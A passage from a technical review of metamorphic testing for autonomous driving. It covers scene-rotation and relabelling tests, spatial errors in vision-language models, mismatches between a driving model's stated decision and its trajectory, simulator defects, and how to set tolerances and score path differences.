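| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 2.5% |

The last column covers only questions the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph. On comparable up–down questions, mirroring the columns changed 3 to 8 per cent of the answers, so the effect is mostly specific to left and right.

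There are only two possible answers, however, so any disturbance that changes a model's answer looks like a successful mirror. Shifting the codes by half the image width also changed about 80 per cent of the left–right answers. To address this, Cui and colleagues rearranged the columns at random. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept it. The codes therefore carry the direction, but less cleanly than the headline figures suggest. The test of the language model's own position numbers is also weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because its design gives the horizontal numbers very little effect.

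In these models, "left" mostly means "in a lower-numbered column of the picture". This meaning doesn't depend on compass direction, so rotating the whole scene doesn't change it. A car on the right of a rear camera's image is on the ego vehicle's left, so the model has to combine the column with the camera's name. Cui and colleagues also found that when software splits one image into separately encoded tiles, the language model uses the order of the tiles. Six camera images are also encoded separately, so their order may matter in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

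Models also have trouble telling how a whole picture is oriented. RotBench, a benchmark from August 2025, rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models for the angle. Most recognised an upright picture, but none could reliably distinguish a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. Like DeepTest, which tilted images, RotBench rotates the picture rather than the scene it shows.

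### Six models on driving images

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open vision-language models in November with 520 driving images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions. The questions covered bad weather and junctions, and a separate set based on nuScenes images asked about road users to the left, to the right or ahead. Each question also appeared in two paraphrases and one negated form. The table gives results for the nuScenes set, and the table's second column covers only the questions about position.

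| Model | Correct on position | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no | Consistent under paraphrase | Correct when negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 48.2% | 92.3% | 14.2% | 61.1% | 54.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 64.1% | 51.9% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 49.4% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.4% | 41.3% | 83.5% | 56.2% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 70.8% | 62.4% | 74.9% | 57.8% | 40.6% |
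| InternVL3 8B | 69.6% | 67.1% | 73.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.4% | 51.3% | 88.0% | 55.3% | 56.8% |

A paraphrase is a form of relabelling, so it should not change the answer. The answer stayed the same 79 to 87 per cent of the time on the weather questions, but only 55 to 61 per cent of the time on this set. How far this is above chance depends on the scoring. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50 per cent of the time if the score compares two wordings at a time, but only 25 per cent of the time if all three wordings have to agree.

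Negation is a metamorphic relation in which the answer has to change. If the answer to "should the driver stop?" is yes, the answer to "should the driver not stop?" should be no. On negated weather questions, five of the six models scored between 37 and 52 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 73 per cent.

A driving system that always stops has a flip rate of zero, and Moondream comes close to behaving like one. It answered "yes" so often that it was right on 92 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 14 per cent of those whose correct answer was "no", so it would seldom change its answer when a tester rotated the scene.

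A model that ignores the images could also have a low flip rate. DriveBench, a benchmark from January 2025, tested driving questions with degraded pictures and with no picture at all, and models still gave plausible answers. Gangisetty and colleagues repeated the test with blank images and found the same behaviour. Some models confidently recommended manoeuvres, while others inconsistently refused to answer. A tester should therefore include changes that ought to alter the decision, such as removing the other car, before treating a low flip rate as evidence of robustness.

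### Answer order, camera names and vehicle numbers

In *WaymoQA*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a set of 35,000 questions and answers about dangerous traffic situations seen through eight cameras. Each test question has four options, and the correct one appears equally often in each position. They report that results remain stable when the options are reordered.

That is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show how many individual answers flip. The team's fine-tuned model got 68.3 per cent of the image questions right. It could get that score in both orders and still be right in one order and wrong in the other on up to 63 per cent of the questions. The real figure is probably far lower, but finding it requires comparing the answers question by question.

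Studies of general decision models make that comparison and find large effects. *Maya a1* (November 2026) tested Laya, a model that picks from a list of options without writing out an answer. Changing only the order of the options changed its answer on 25.8 per cent of questions. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples with shuffled options reduced this to 7.2 per cent, and a redesign that lays the options out in parallel reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

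*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (November 2026) found that models kept less of their accuracy under the worst option order as the number of options grew. The effect also built up when a task required several decisions in a row, as driving does.

*Consider, Then Choose* (October 2026) gives part of the reason. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, the share of questions on which Gemma 4 12B was uncertain rose from 7 to 29 per cent, and shuffling the options can easily change an uncertain choice. A planner with nearly tied candidate paths has the same weakness. Order should matter less in a short menu of "yield", "proceed" and "stop" than in one that combines a dozen speeds and lanes.

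Apparently no one has published a test that renames the cameras in a driving prompt but keeps the information about where each one points. The closest evidence concerns whether models can use camera names at all. For each of 122 questions, Wang and colleagues showed models six images from nuScenes and asked which camera held the evidence needed to answer it. The allowed replies were the six camera names and "none".

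| Model (tested 2026) | Correct camera | Correct answer when given the right image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 66.4% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 78.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's choice of camera was no better than picking one of the seven replies at random, which would give 14.3 per cent. Even Claude found the right camera for only 46 per cent of the questions with evidence at the side, compared with 97 per cent of those with evidence at the front. Wang and colleagues list a preference for the front camera among the typical errors. They can't tell whether the models favour the name CAM_FRONT or the front image, since the two always go together. Giving the cameras neutral names, with a line stating where each one points, would separate the two explanations.

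There seems to be no direct evidence about vehicle numbers. Changing "Vehicle 7" to "Vehicle 12" throughout a driving prompt would be a new test and would take very little effort.

### From the sentence to the path

Vision-language-action models write out reasoning or a decision, then output a trajectory. A change in the text affects how the car drives only if the trajectory changes too.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning of four such models and kept the images the same. One edit rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because a model may react to any new wording, they also paraphrased the original reasoning and subtracted the effect:

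effect of the edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

The table gives this effect as an average distance along the path. For scale, it also shows how far the path moved when the cameras went blank. The last column counts how often the path ended on the side named in the unedited reasoning.

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Cameras blank | Path ended on the stated side |
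|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 behave in opposite ways. AutoVLA's path nearly always agreed with its text, but rewriting the text moved the path very little. The two probably agree because both follow from the same images and driving instruction, not because one causes the other. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved the path by 0.45 m, more than reversing its meaning did.

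Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to what the text said, yet its path ended on the stated side in fewer than half of the scenes. Some of that mismatch may come from bends in the road, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a stopped truck on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. But bends can't easily explain why the median endpoints of paths labelled "left" and "right" were only 1 cm apart.

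In November, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) made a similar comparison for speed in *Commit2Drive*, using closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. They used a fixed rule to sort each planned trajectory into one of four decisions. A trajectory counts as stopping if its final speed is below 0.5 m/s, as slowing down or accelerating if its speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and otherwise as keeping speed. They then compared this decision with the one the model had stated.

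The stated decisions of MindDrive, an existing model, contradicted its plan on 83.5 per cent of frames. Choosing at random from the four decision classes would produce a contradiction 75 per cent of the time. The 83.5 per cent figure depends partly on how Zhang and colleagues translated MindDrive's own phrases into those classes, and when they looked only at decisions to stop or slow down, the mismatch was 19.8 per cent. But some of the contradictions were dangerous. In one run, MindDrive's stated decision for five frames was to keep a slow or moderate speed while its plan was to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds later.

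In recorded simulator frames where MindDrive's stated decision and trajectory conflicted, the decision was wrong 71 per cent of the time and the trajectory 13 per cent, compared with an expert's trajectory. A test that scored only MindDrive's sentences would therefore measure the less accurate of its two outputs.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own model to plan a trajectory for every safe decision in a scene, so that the stated decision determined the plan. This cut contradictions between the two to 1.8 per cent on a ten-route subset. The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4 per cent of frames, because the system replans before it finishes each plan.

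A paired test of such a model needs to record the stated manoeuvre, the planned path and the driven path in both runs. At the two-car crossing, a model could answer "yield" in both orientations and still drive through in one of them. It could also change its answer from "yield" to "proceed" but brake in both runs.

### Larger and newer models

Many of these errors seem to be disappearing as models improve. The best score on the compass questions rose from 60 to 92 per cent in about a year, and o1's remaining errors were almost all on the ambiguous road template. In Studdiford and Lupyan's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87, while people averaged 71. *Consider, Then Choose* found that option order changed fewer answers in Gemma 4 12B than in the older Qwen3-8B. The two models were uncertain about equally often, so the paper attributed the difference to the newer model's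 weaker response to order. The newest proprietary model with a version number in any of these tests is GPT-5.4, and companies have released stronger ones since. A leading model at the end of 2026 is unlikely to confuse east with north often in a sentence as simple as the crossing example.

Models have improved less at using several cameras together. *CrossView* (August 2026), a benchmark that includes driving scenes, found that even leading vision-language models struggled to combine evidence from different cameras and to pick the most informative one. The weakness appeared across model families and sizes, which suggests that increasing model size alone won't remove it.

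The models used for driving are also much smaller than the top scorers in these tables. Zhang and colleagues used a language model with half a billion parameters, and one planning step still took 260 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. In Cohn and Blackwell's tests, o1 typically took 7 seconds to reply and DeepSeek-R1 took 34. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle in the example reaches the crossing after 2 seconds and would be 50 m past it before o1 answered. Faster hardware and better small models will narrow that gap, but for now a large model's high score is weak evidence of how well the small model in a car would perform.

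## Running the paired test

A paired test takes eight steps:

1. Choose the source scenes. They should call for different manoeuvres, so that a system that always stops will stand out. Some should be close calls like the two-car crossing, where a small error can reverse the decision.
2. Choose the angles and renamings before seeing any output. Apply them separately at first, because a flip after a combined change doesn't tell you which part caused it.
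3. Transform every input on the scene rotation checklist, or every reference to a renamed item.
4. Check that the copy keeps every relative distance, heading and side.
5. Fix the random seeds, which are the starting values that determine a program's random draws.
6. Run the original and the copy several times each.
7. Turn the copy's output back. If the scene was rotated by α and then shifted by (a, b), subtract (a, b) first and rotate by −α afterwards. Leave steering angles and other outputs in the vehicle's own frame as they are.
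8. Compare the decisions, and compare the paths at matching times.

### Preparing the copy

The tester has to transform the data before the driving system converts it to the ego vehicle's frame, by editing the map and scenario files for a closed-loop test or the stored messages for recorded data. Rotating the data after that conversion produces headings that the network would never receive in a car, which is the problem with Hagedorn and colleagues' test of AD-MLP.

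A copy rotated by zero degrees is a useful control. It goes through the same scripts as the other copies, so if the planner's decisions on it differ from those on the original by more than the noise floor, the scripts have changed something they shouldn't. Another control is a planner with a deliberate fault, such as one that yields only when heading north. If the test finds no flips in that planner's decisions, the rotation probably isn't reaching it.

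A simulator can also change a correct copy while loading it. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, tested the CARLA function that places road users in a scene, which should refuse to place a vehicle where it would overlap another. The function allowed an overlap in one position but refused when the new vehicle was turned one degree to the left. Checking the positions read back from the running simulator is therefore safer than checking only the files.

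Fixing the seeds makes the random numbers the same in both runs, but they may not have equivalent effects in the two scenes. Suppose a planner randomly nudges one of its candidate paths 0.3 m east. With the same seed, the nudge also points east in the scene turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, where the equivalent nudge would point north. The tester can rotate the random nudge as well, or run many seeds and compare how often each decision occurs in the two scenes.

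Shuffling the vehicle list causes a similar problem. If a simulator randomly draws each driver's patience in list order, reordering the list can give the approaching car a less patient driver. Each random draw should be tied to a particular vehicle, whatever its place in the list.

### How many angles and shuffles to run

Quarter turns are a good place to start because they only swap coordinates and change signs. This arithmetic is exact, so rounding in the rotation can't explain a flipped decision. But quarter turns miss faults that come from square grids, from training on grid-like street plans and from networks built around four rotations.

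Suppose a planner decides differently over a range of headings w degrees wide. Test angles spaced s degrees apart will always hit that range if w is at least s. If w is smaller and the range is equally likely to lie anywhere, the chance of hitting it is w/s. The table applies this to a range 10 degrees wide, for 100 scenes and closed-loop runs of 20 seconds each. It leaves out repeats and runs of the original scenes.

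| Spacing of angles | Turned copies to run | Running time | Chance of hitting the range, per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 300 | 1.7 hours | 11% |
| 45 degrees | 700 | 3.9 hours | 22% |
| 10 degrees | 3,500 | 19 hours | 100% |
| 1 degree | 35,900 | 8.3 days | 100% |

Open-loop tests are much faster. If a planner needs a tenth of a second per plan, the one-degree sweep takes about an hour. A sensible compromise is to run the sweep in open loop and test only a few angles in closed loop. These should include 45 degrees, some irregular angles, and any angle at which the decision flipped in the sweep.

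Even a sweep in one-degree steps can miss a narrow fault. If the fault appears only when a heading is within 0.1 degrees of the jump from +180 to −180, the faulty range is 0.2 degrees wide and the sweep has a 20 per cent chance of hitting it. It's better to calculate the rotation angle that puts a chosen road user's heading at the jump, and test just either side of it.

The number of possible shuffles grows too quickly to test them all. If a fraction p of the orders changes the decision, k random shuffles all miss the fault with probability

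(1 − p)^k

If a random shuffle of the list has a 5 per cent chance of changing the decision, ten shuffles will miss the change 60 per cent of the time, and 59 are needed to bring that below 5 per cent. A few deliberately chosen orders are also worth including, such as the full list reversed, or the approaching car placed first and then last.

### Running the original and the copy

Zhang ran one CARLA scenario repeatedly under identical conditions and got different outcomes. A cyclist was supposed to start crossing the road once the ego vehicle came within a set distance. In the first run the cyclist set off immediately and the ego vehicle waited. In some later runs the cyclist started a second or two late, and the ego vehicle couldn't stop in time to avoid a collision.

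The test software reloaded the simulation each time, so leftover vehicles don't explain the delay. Zhang suspects computing load or a timing conflict, because the problem didn't appear when the scenario ran on its own. A delay like this can easily change a decision. If the other car at the two-car crossing started one second late, the gap between arrivals would grow from one second to two.

Runs should alternate between the original scene and its altered copy. If a tester runs all the originals first and the computer slows down later, the delay will look like an effect of rotation. The driving software also needs a restart between runs, since a tracker or planner may keep data from the previous orientation.

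The tester should record positions and speeds instead of relying on a simulator's pass or fail result. Zhang found that CARLA's maximum speed check compared the limit with the vehicle's current speed, not the highest speed it had reached, so a vehicle that broke the limit passed if it then slowed down.

### One plan, a whole drive or a single module

In an open-loop test, both versions of the planner receive exactly matching inputs, so any difference beyond the noise floor must come from the planner. But the test can't show whether the vehicle would recover from the difference or crash because of it.

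In a closed-loop test, the comparison becomes harder to interpret as the drive goes on. Once the ego vehicle brakes in one run and continues in the other, the two scenes are no longer copies, and any later flips may all be consequences of the first. If the tester saves the input to every planning cycle, they can find the first cycle where the decisions differ and rerun it in open loop.

Testers can likewise test one module or the whole system. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, has module tests for mirroring. In a copy of its code published by Qodo, a software-testing company, one test gives the steering planner a path offset by 3 m to one side and then by 3 m to the other. The planned headings must be equal and opposite to three decimal places of a degree. Mirroring is fair here because the module receives a path to follow and no priority rules.

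A module test can be this strict because little else affects the output, but it can't detect a mismatch between modules. If one module reports headings clockwise from north and the next reads them as anticlockwise from east, each could still pass its own test. The mismatch would have no effect on a road running north-east, where both conventions give 45 degrees.

I would test the whole system first, then use the modules to locate any fault. To do this, I would record each module's output in both runs, rotate the copy's outputs back to the original orientation, and compare the runs module by module, in the order the data passes through. I would start looking for the fault in the first module where the difference exceeds that module's noise floor.

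### A lane-keeping bug that 40 standard scenarios missed

Lane-keeping assistance steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. In *Enhancing Euro NCAP Standards with Metamorphic Testing*, Iqbal, Han and colleagues (2021) tested the system built into MATLAB and Simulink, which engineers use to simulate vehicles. They began with 40 prebuilt scenarios from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. None revealed a failure.

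Applying one simple metamorphic relation, "equivalence under geometric transformation", immediately exposed a bug that nobody had reported. The MATLAB team confirmed the bug and corrected the lane-keeping code.

A standard scenario can miss a fault like this because it checks each run separately. A car that drives 10 cm left of the lane centre on one road and 10 cm right of it on a rotated copy might pass both times, but the difference between the runs would break the relation. The prebuilt roads may also not have covered the conditions that triggered the bug.

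Iqbal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of Advanced Driver-Assistance System (ADAS) simulation platforms*, extended the work to the lane-keeping systems of the Simulink, CarMaker and 51Sim-One Cloud platforms. Ordinary tests again revealed no issues on any of them. Tests based on geometric transformations revealed several issues, and the MATLAB team and IPG Automotive, which makes CarMaker, later confirmed some of them.

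Iqbal's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Metamorphic Relations for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems and Simulation Platforms*, covers three simulators: MATLAB/Simulink, 51Sim-One and esmini. Iqbal reports faults in both the simulators and the driver-assistance software, and says the vendors confirmed them.

The three abstracts don't specify which transformation exposed the 2021 bug, what caused it or how far the car deviated. "Geometric transformation" could mean a rotation, a shift or a reflection, and the 2023 abstract mentions only a general symmetry pattern. Zhang describes the 2023 study differently, saying its tests varied road curvature, vehicle speed and environmental factors. The case is good evidence that comparing transformed scenes can find faults that standard scenarios miss, but it doesn't establish that the lane-keeping system depended on compass direction.

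According to MathWorks' *Lane Keeping Assist System*, such a controller reduces the car's sideways distance from the lane centre and its angle relative to the lane. Rotating the scene changes neither quantity, so it should not change the controller's behaviour, provided the software calculates both correctly. The software could get the angle wrong by subtracting the car's heading from the lane's without allowing for the jump at 180 degrees. It is unknown whether the MATLAB bug was of this kind.

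### Separating system faults from simulator faults

Iqbal and colleagues described the bug in 2021 as a fault in a lane-keeping system, but their 2023 paper is about bugs in simulation platforms. It is hard to tell whether a fault is in the controller or the simulator when the same company supplies both. Repeating the test on three platforms doesn't resolve this, because each platform came with its own lane-keeping system, so the controller and the simulator changed together.

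To separate them, the tester has to change one and keep the other. Four checks do this in different ways:

| Check | Driving system is the likely cause if | Simulator is the likely cause if |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the driving system with a simple controller that uses only relative distances and angles | The difference disappears | The difference remains |
| Record the system's inputs in the original run, turn them exactly and replay them without the simulator | The decision still changes | The decision stays the same |
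| Replay the original steering and pedal commands in the turned scene | The vehicle follows the turned path | The vehicle leaves the turned path |
| Run the same driving system in a second simulator | The same change appears | The change disappears |

The first check is easiest when the software already separates the parts. For instance, the test model in MathWorks' *Lane Keeping Assist with Lane Detection* has one subsystem for the controller and another for the vehicle and its environment, so a tester can replace the controller without changing the other subsystem.

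Replaying recorded inputs is the most direct check, because it removes the simulator. It works best on the first planning cycle where the decisions differ. The tester also has to replay the earlier cycles, since most systems use past observations.

The second simulator gives weaker evidence. If both simulators load a map from the same faulty conversion script, the fault will appear in both. A planner's fault may also disappear in the second simulator only because the traffic there behaves slightly differently and the decision is no longer close.

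Zhang's work with NIO, a Chinese carmaker, suggests that simulator faults are common enough to justify these checks. Zhang used metamorphic testing on an automatic parking function in NIO's own simulator and found 28 defects. Other methods had found only three of them. Zhang attributes all 28 to the simulator. This may be partly because developers give priority to problems found on real roads and have learned from false alarms to distrust simulation results. If so, some real faults in the parking function could have gone unconfirmed.

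The simulator's handling of poles caused one of the defects, which looked very much like a planning fault. Four poles stood at the corners of a parking space, too close together for the car to fit between them, and the function correctly reported that the car was blocked. When Zhang removed two diagonally opposite poles, the car shifted gears repeatedly and the function reported that it couldn't plan a route. A later update fixed the defect.

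Another defect depended on the angle of a wall. Zhang placed a wall 8 m long and 0.1 m thick behind a parking space, at 47 degrees. The simulator treated the wall as a solid block that extended into the space, which triggered emergency braking. If the simulator used the smallest box aligned with the map's axes, the block would have measured about 5.5 by 5.9 m. At 0 or 90 degrees, the box would match the wall exactly, so a test that started with a wall parallel to the axes and rotated it only by quarter turns would have missed the fault.

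Zhang also turned a car and its parking space together by angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and the car parked successfully in the examples shown, at 0, 35 and 76 degrees. This is close to rotating the whole scene, but the road and the other objects stayed where they were. The successes are encouraging, but a failure would have been hard to interpret because the car's angle to the road had also changed.

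Before looking for a fault in either program, the tester should check that the relation itself is correct. Of the 36 relations that Zhang proposed for the NIO tests, five only corrected misunderstandings about how the system worked. An incomplete copy also causes false alarms.

### Tests on simulated drones

Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, tested a simulated drone that flew between two points 100 m apart, avoiding obstacles on the way, and then flew back. The drone's avoidance method acts as if each obstacle repelled it. If d is the distance to the obstacle and d₀ the range at which avoidance begins, the strength of the repulsion comes from

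U = ½ k (1/d − 1/d₀)²

where k is a constant, and U is zero beyond d₀. Compass direction doesn't appear in the formula.

Over 15 runs, the drone most often made about 12 avoidance manoeuvres on the way out and 6 on the way back. In one run it flew 190 m in 252 seconds going out and 127 m in 76 seconds coming back. Adigun and colleagues had planned to require the same number of manoeuvres in both directions, but they realised that the drone could reasonably take a different route back, so they instead required at least one manoeuvre each way.

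Flying back along a route is different from turning the scene. On its return, the drone approached one of the obstacles, a fire truck, from the other side. If a tester turned the truck, the other obstacles and the route together by 180 degrees, the drone would face the same task as on the original flight, and the number of manoeuvres should match to within the noise floor.

That noise floor can be large. When two drones with identical settings flew towards the same target from different starting points, most runs took between one and three minutes. One took more than 13 minutes because the drones kept dodging in the same direction and moving further from the target. Adigun and colleagues found that a tiny delay at take-off could strongly affect what followed. A tester who ran each version only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of rotation.

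They also had to decide how much difference to tolerate. In a test without obstacles, the outward and return flight times initially had to be within 3 seconds of each other. One pair differed by about 7 seconds, apparently because the computer was overloaded, so they raised the limit to 10 seconds and saw no further failures. The explanation is plausible, but a limit chosen after a failure can hide a real fault. Repeating identical flights first would have let them set a limit that didn't depend on the test's result.

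Adigun and colleagues drew on work by Lindvall, Porter and colleagues, who tested an autonomous drone in 2017 using a simulator built with the Unity game engine. Lindvall and colleagues defined several situations that the drone should treat as equivalent. Adigun and colleagues say this approach could find unusual failures, but they don't report how many faults it found.

### What automated test generators change

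Automated generators could save much of the work of preparing copies, but those published in 2025 and 2026 mostly make other kinds of changes.

| Generator | Changes it describes |
|---|---|
| *AutoMT* | Adds road users, signs, lights or markings, and replaces weather or lighting |
| CoCoMagic | Adds a pedestrian, changes the weather or adjusts a vehicle's speed, among other changes |
| AI-augmented testing | Changes lighting, weather and lane layout |
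| Digital twin framework | Changes weather, road layout and surroundings |
| Bug2Scenario | Changes road users, driving tasks, routes and weather |

*AutoMT* is the clearest case because it specifies the changes its language models may choose. They can add an object or replace an environmental condition, but they can't rotate a whole scene or relabel its parts. Within those limits, *AutoMT* produced 46 different changes, compared with 9 in a set based on relations written by experts.

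Deriving tests from traffic rules may also explain the omission. The rules require drivers to stop at a red light, but they don't need to specify that this applies whether the driver is heading north or east. A generator that uses only the rules is therefore unlikely to produce tests that rotate the scene.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a method that searches for scenes and changes that affect two versions of a driving system differently. It runs in closed loop in CARLA. A developer could extend it to rotation tests by adding rotation as another kind of change and searching for scenes where a software update has made the system more sensitive to direction.

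*AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) both use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to alter driving scenes. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure that another tool has found. A language model proposes variations, fixed rules turn them into scenarios, and the team checks whether the original cause of the failure is still present. None of the three papers describes rotating or relabelling scenes.

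Generators that edit images can also produce invalid scenes, a problem that rotation can avoid. Only 41 per cent of *AutoMT*'s follow-up scenes based on German data were valid, and 48 per cent of those based on Californian data. The main reason was that the edited picture often failed to show the requested change. Rotating a scene requires no new pictures if the sun turns with everything else, so a short script can rotate the stored coordinates.

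## Scoring the differences

Each pair in a paired test yields two decisions and two paths, and the tester has to reduce hundreds of pairs to a few numbers. The table lists five useful measures, each of which misses something. In the table, p_t is the ego vehicle's position at time t in the original run, q_t is its position at time t in the copy after rotating it back to the original orientation, n is the number of time points, and α is the rotation angle.

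| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Path distance | D = (1/n) Σ ‖p_t − q_t‖ | Whether the difference matters on that road |
| Flip rate | F = flips / pairs | Whether either decision was right, and how serious the change was |
| Full agreement | A = scenes with the same decision at every angle / all scenes | How many angles disagreed in the other scenes |
| Worst angle | W = the largest F(α) over all tested angles | How the planner does at a typical angle |
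| Change in collisions or rule violations | ΔC = (number in copies − number in originals) / pairs | Opposite changes, which cancel |

ΔC should be reported with the number of scenes that end in a collision only in the original and the number that do so only in the copy, because opposite changes cancel. If there are five of each, ΔC is zero although ten outcomes changed.

### Distance between two paths

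Suppose that at the example crossing the ego vehicle continues at 10 m/s in one run and brakes evenly to a stop 15 m ahead in the other. Over the three seconds it takes to stop, D is 5 m.

Other formulas score the same two runs differently. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) averages the distance from each point on the new path to the nearest point on the original path, ignoring time. If the braking run is the new one, the score is 0 m, because every point it reaches also lies on the other path. If the runs swap places, the score is 3.75 m. This formula detects detours well, but it can completely miss a change from "proceed" to "yield".

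*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches points by time but takes the square root of the summed squared distances without dividing by the number of points. A constant gap of 10 cm therefore scores 1 m on a plan with 100 points and 0.5 m on a plan with 25. Distances from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

Splitting the distance into a sideways part and a part along the road also helps. A vehicle 2.1 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.7 m to spare on each side, so a sideways shift of 1 m puts it over the line. Stopping 1 m earlier is usually harmless.

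### How the tolerance changes the result

Two acceptable paths rarely match exactly, so testers set a tolerance, ε, and count only differences larger than that. The choice of ε can decide the result. For example, *DeepRoad* (Zhang et al., 2018), an early study of steering networks, used an image generator to make clear-weather driving frames look snowy or rainy, then counted the frames on which the predicted steering angle changed by more than ε. The study did not rotate any scenes, but a test of rotation could use the same count.

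| Weather and model | ε = 10° | ε = 20° | ε = 30° | ε = 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

In rain, Rwightman looks nearly as inconsistent as Chauffeur at 10 degrees, but at 40 degrees Rwightman has no violations and Chauffeur has 71. Rwightman also has more violations in rain than in snow at 10 degrees, but fewer at 20.

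That second reversal may not be real, because the counts have no denominators. The source videos had 15,212 and 5,614 frames, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which frames each row covers. If the snow rows came from the longer video and the rain rows from the shorter one, Rwightman's rate would be higher in rain at 20 degrees as well. In Autumn's row for rain, every difference above 10 degrees was also above 40, which suggests that the model failed completely on those images.

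*Decictor* sets its tolerance on a map. It tests Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, by adding traffic cones and vehicles that should leave the best path unchanged. It then divides the map into 2 m cells and compares C and C′, the sets of cells that the two driven paths cross:

overlap = |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

The paths count as consistent if the overlap is greater than 0.6. To see what that number permits, take a path of n cells that leaves the original for k cells, crosses k other cells instead and then rejoins. Its overlap is

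(n − k) / (n + k)

which falls to 0.6 when k is a quarter of n. With a threshold of 0.8, it would take only a ninth. On a 100 m route, the first threshold flags detours of 25 m or more and the second flags detours of about 11 m. On a 400 m route, a detour has to last 100 m before the first threshold flags it, so the same needless swerve can fail on a short route and pass on a long one.

Using cells affects a rotation test in two more ways. A car that waits five seconds and then drives through the crossing covers the same cells as one that never waits, so the overlap is 1 even though the decision changed. And if two straight paths run 2 cm apart on either side of a cell edge, they share no cells, so their overlap is 0.

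*Decictor* flagged an average of 63.9 scenes per repetition across six driving tasks. Cheng and colleagues kept only those in which every author judged the new path clearly worse, which left 38.7. The share kept varied widely between tasks, from all 9.0 in lane following to 1.1 of 5.8 in the task with the fewest confirmed cases. Evidently, a threshold that is about right for one kind of road can be much too strict for another. Cheng and colleagues list the choice of threshold among the threats to their results.

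Flip rates also depend on a tolerance, though it is less visible. Under the *Commit2Drive* rule for stopping, final speeds of 0.49 and 0.51 m/s count as different decisions. As with the drones' flight times, a tester should set every such limit in advance, based on both the room available on the road and the variation between identical runs. *DeepRoad* publishes its counts at several tolerances, which lets readers check whether the conclusion depends on the tolerance chosen.

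### Many angles and the worst one

Full agreement falls as the tester adds angles. If each rotation independently flipped the decision in 4 per cent of scenes, 88 per cent of scenes would show full agreement across three rotations, but only 24 per cent would across 35. In practice, flips tend to occur in the same scenes, so agreement usually falls more slowly, but the figure still cannot be interpreted without the number of angles.

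The error at the worst angle matters because an average can hide it. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, the ordinary network's error is 0.6 degrees higher on average over the three orientations than in the training orientation, but 4.3 degrees higher at the worst angle.

The worst angle in a sweep usually looks worse than it is, because it is picked from many noisy measurements. Suppose a planner has no sensitivity to direction, and chance alone flips 1.5 per cent of its decisions. With 200 scenes, the tester should expect an average of three flips per angle. If chance acted separately at each angle, the worst of 359 angles would typically have about nine flips, or 4.5 per cent. The tester should therefore repeat the worst angle with fresh runs and report the second result.

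### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor depends heavily on how much of the system is running. Huai and colleagues recorded 231,463 plans from Apollo and tried to reproduce them both by rerunning the whole system in the simulator and by feeding reconstructed inputs to the planner alone. The distances use their summed formula.

| Tolerance | Plans matched by rerunning the whole system | Plans matched by rerunning the planner alone |
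|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.5% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 m | 22.7% | 98.9% |
| 1.62 m | 62.6% | 99.0% |
| 6.99 m | 72.0% | 99.3% |

Apollo's planner gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the few mismatches in the last column presumably come from imperfectly reconstructed inputs. In the whole system, messages reach the planner at slightly different times in each run, so the plans diverge. This variation could hide a small effect of direction that is obvious when the planner is tested alone.

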